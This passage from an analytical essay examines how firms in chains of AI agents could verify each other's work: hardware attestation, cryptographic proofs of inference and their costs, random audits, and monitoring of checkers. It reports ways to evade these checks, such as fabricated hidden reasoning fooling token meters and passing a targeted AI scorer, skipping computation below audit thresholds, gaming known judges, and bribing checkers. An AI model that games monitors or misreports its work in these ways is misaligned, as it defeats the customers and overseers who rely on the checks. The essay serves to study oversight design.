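Firms also have legitimate reasons to keep their payments private, since a ledger can show customers and rivals who their suppliers are and what those suppliers charge. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could solve part of this problem. Firm B could prove that it had paid somebody at least 1/2 without naming firm C. But the proof wouldn't show whether C had paid some of it back.

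### Records and proofs of the computation

A supplier could instead document how it did the work. The simplest record is a signed log of its agents' activity, but Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that this log comes from the party the customer suspects. A more convincing record needs either special hardware or cryptography.

The hardware approach adds less overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes chips that encrypt the work in progress and sign a measurement of the software loaded at launch. A customer can compare that measurement with what the supplier promised to run. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the overhead is less than 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. These designs also do not protect against physical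 attack, which is a serious weakness if the machine is in the supplier's own building.

Hoque and colleagues suggest using such hardware as a meter. It could reliably count the tokens in visible text. But for hidden reasoning, a provider could still feed the meter text that no model had written for that request, unless the model also ran inside the protected hardware.

A cryptographic proof shows that a particular model, fixed in advance, produced a particular answer, without requiring trust in a chip maker. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds. Creating one takes much longer, roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token in the systems they list, which differ widely in model size and hardware.

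*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) took 41 to 50 times as long to prove a model's computation as to run it. The proof for a request of 4,096 tokens cost 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. Hoque and colleagues say that the most advanced reasoning models sell for tens of dollars per million tokens. Sable is suitable only for models with public weights, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal secret weights. FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, hides the weights and works with a model of 400.7 billion parameters, but Solberg notes that by default each proof checks only one token. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary server takes to process the prompt.

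Proofs can also cover an agent's entire run. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) generated a proof of one run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds and verified it in 0.28 seconds.

At these prices, proving every task would cost far more than the rents it removed. A customer could instead demand proof of a random sample. If a proof costs 50 times as much as the computation, proving one task in 500 adds 10% to the cost of computing. But deterring a supplier that gains 0.2 from each lie then requires an expected loss of at least 100 when it is caught, which brings back the problem of firms that can't bear losses.

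In Song's system, the provider commits to a record of all its work, and a random draw then determines which parts it has to prove. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every request without detection. Lowering that share to 10% makes the proof 6.6 times as expensive. If a task is worth 1 and should cost 0.6, its true cost could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6 at the default settings, a range narrow enough for one link. At 10%, the true cost lies between 0.54 and 0.6, which is narrow enough for two links.

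Other designs save time by accepting weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a record of a computation and 12.44 milliseconds to verify a proof. An older system needed 388.3 seconds to create a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model. The faster method gives up some cryptographic assurance and relies on assumptions about how models behave.

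Even with a perfect proof of an agent's computation, Song's system doesn't establish whether the information the agent gets from outside tools is true. In a chain, a report from C is outside information to B's agent, so a proof of B's computation doesn't cover C's. The customer would need a separate proof from each tier.

### Who checks the checkers

A customer with many suppliers will probably delegate some of the checking too. In a chain where A delegates to B and B delegates to C, Tomašev and colleagues propose that A monitor B's ability to monitor C. This saves A from inspecting all of C's work, but a good checker is hard to assess because its mistakes are rare. Suppose that 20 of C's 100 reports contain errors and B catches 16 of them. B passes on the other 84 reports, of which 4 are wrong, so A finds an average of one missed error for every 21 reports it examines. If B caught 19 of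 the 20, A would find one for every 81. A would learn more for the same effort by planting known errors among the reports. But this measures only how well B finds errors, and B could do that well while still hiding what C charges.

B may also stop checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can either do a task or hand it to an AI system, and who decides how carefully to check the result. In the main numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 to the worker, failure means a loss of 6, and using the AI is free. Doing the task personally is therefore worth 1.4 more, before counting effort. A worker who is bad at checking will do the task if the effort counts for slightly less than 1.4. If it counts for slightly more, the same worker hands over every task and checks none, so the success rate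 drops from 75% to 65%.

Checking can start just as suddenly. By their formulas, a worker whose own effort costs 1 does every task personally until checking skill reaches about 0.35 on the model's scale. Just above that level, the worker hands over every task and puts about three quarters of the maximum effort into checking. The same logic could apply to B when it supervises C's agent. If the agent's success rate rose from 65% to 95%, B would find only a seventh as many errors with the same effort, and might stop checking even though A still cared about the 5% of tasks that failed.

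An AI judge could make B's checks cheaper, but the evidence on such judges is mixed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so B's judge may be too lenient if it and C's agent are copies of the same model. Suppliers can also tailor their work to the judge if they know which one B will use. In an experiment by Hoque and colleagues, fabricated reasoning passed the AI scorer it was designed for 73% of the time. When the auditor chose a different scorer after the provider had committed to its text, at most 28% passed.

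### Checks at every link

Supporters of long chains of agents can reply that AI checks are becoming cheap enough to run at every link. An audit that costs a few cents and takes a few minutes of computing is affordable even for small jobs, at a price no human auditor could match. This reply is convincing for losses from bad work, because a check at each link can stop an error before the next agent builds on it.

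But audits also make mistakes. If each audit has a 5% chance of accusing an honest supplier, independent audits of a chain of ten honest suppliers have a 40% chance of accusing at least one. If an accused supplier forfeits a bond of 1/4, each honest supplier expects to lose 0.0125 per job and will want to recover that in its price.

Confidentiality makes some facts harder to verify than others. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, argue that if a provider already runs a model without seeing the customer's data, verifying the computation adds little overhead. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, proposes that parties commit to records in advance and examine random samples on computers isolated from any network. Such methods can protect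 prompts and model weights, but they can't keep a supplier's cost secret and also remove the rent it earns from that secrecy. Low-cost suppliers therefore have the most reason to resist a cost check, while high-cost suppliers may welcome one because it justifies a higher price.

Whether a supplier can collude with the checker depends on who owns the checker. An agent that faithfully serves the customer has no use for a bribe, but a supplier can bribe an outside firm that runs the checks, just as a worker can bribe a human supervisor. The customer could run its own checks with a judge the supplier can't identify in advance. The customer would still have to consider who built the judge, because a company that sells tokens to the supplier earns less if its judge reports that the supplier used too many.
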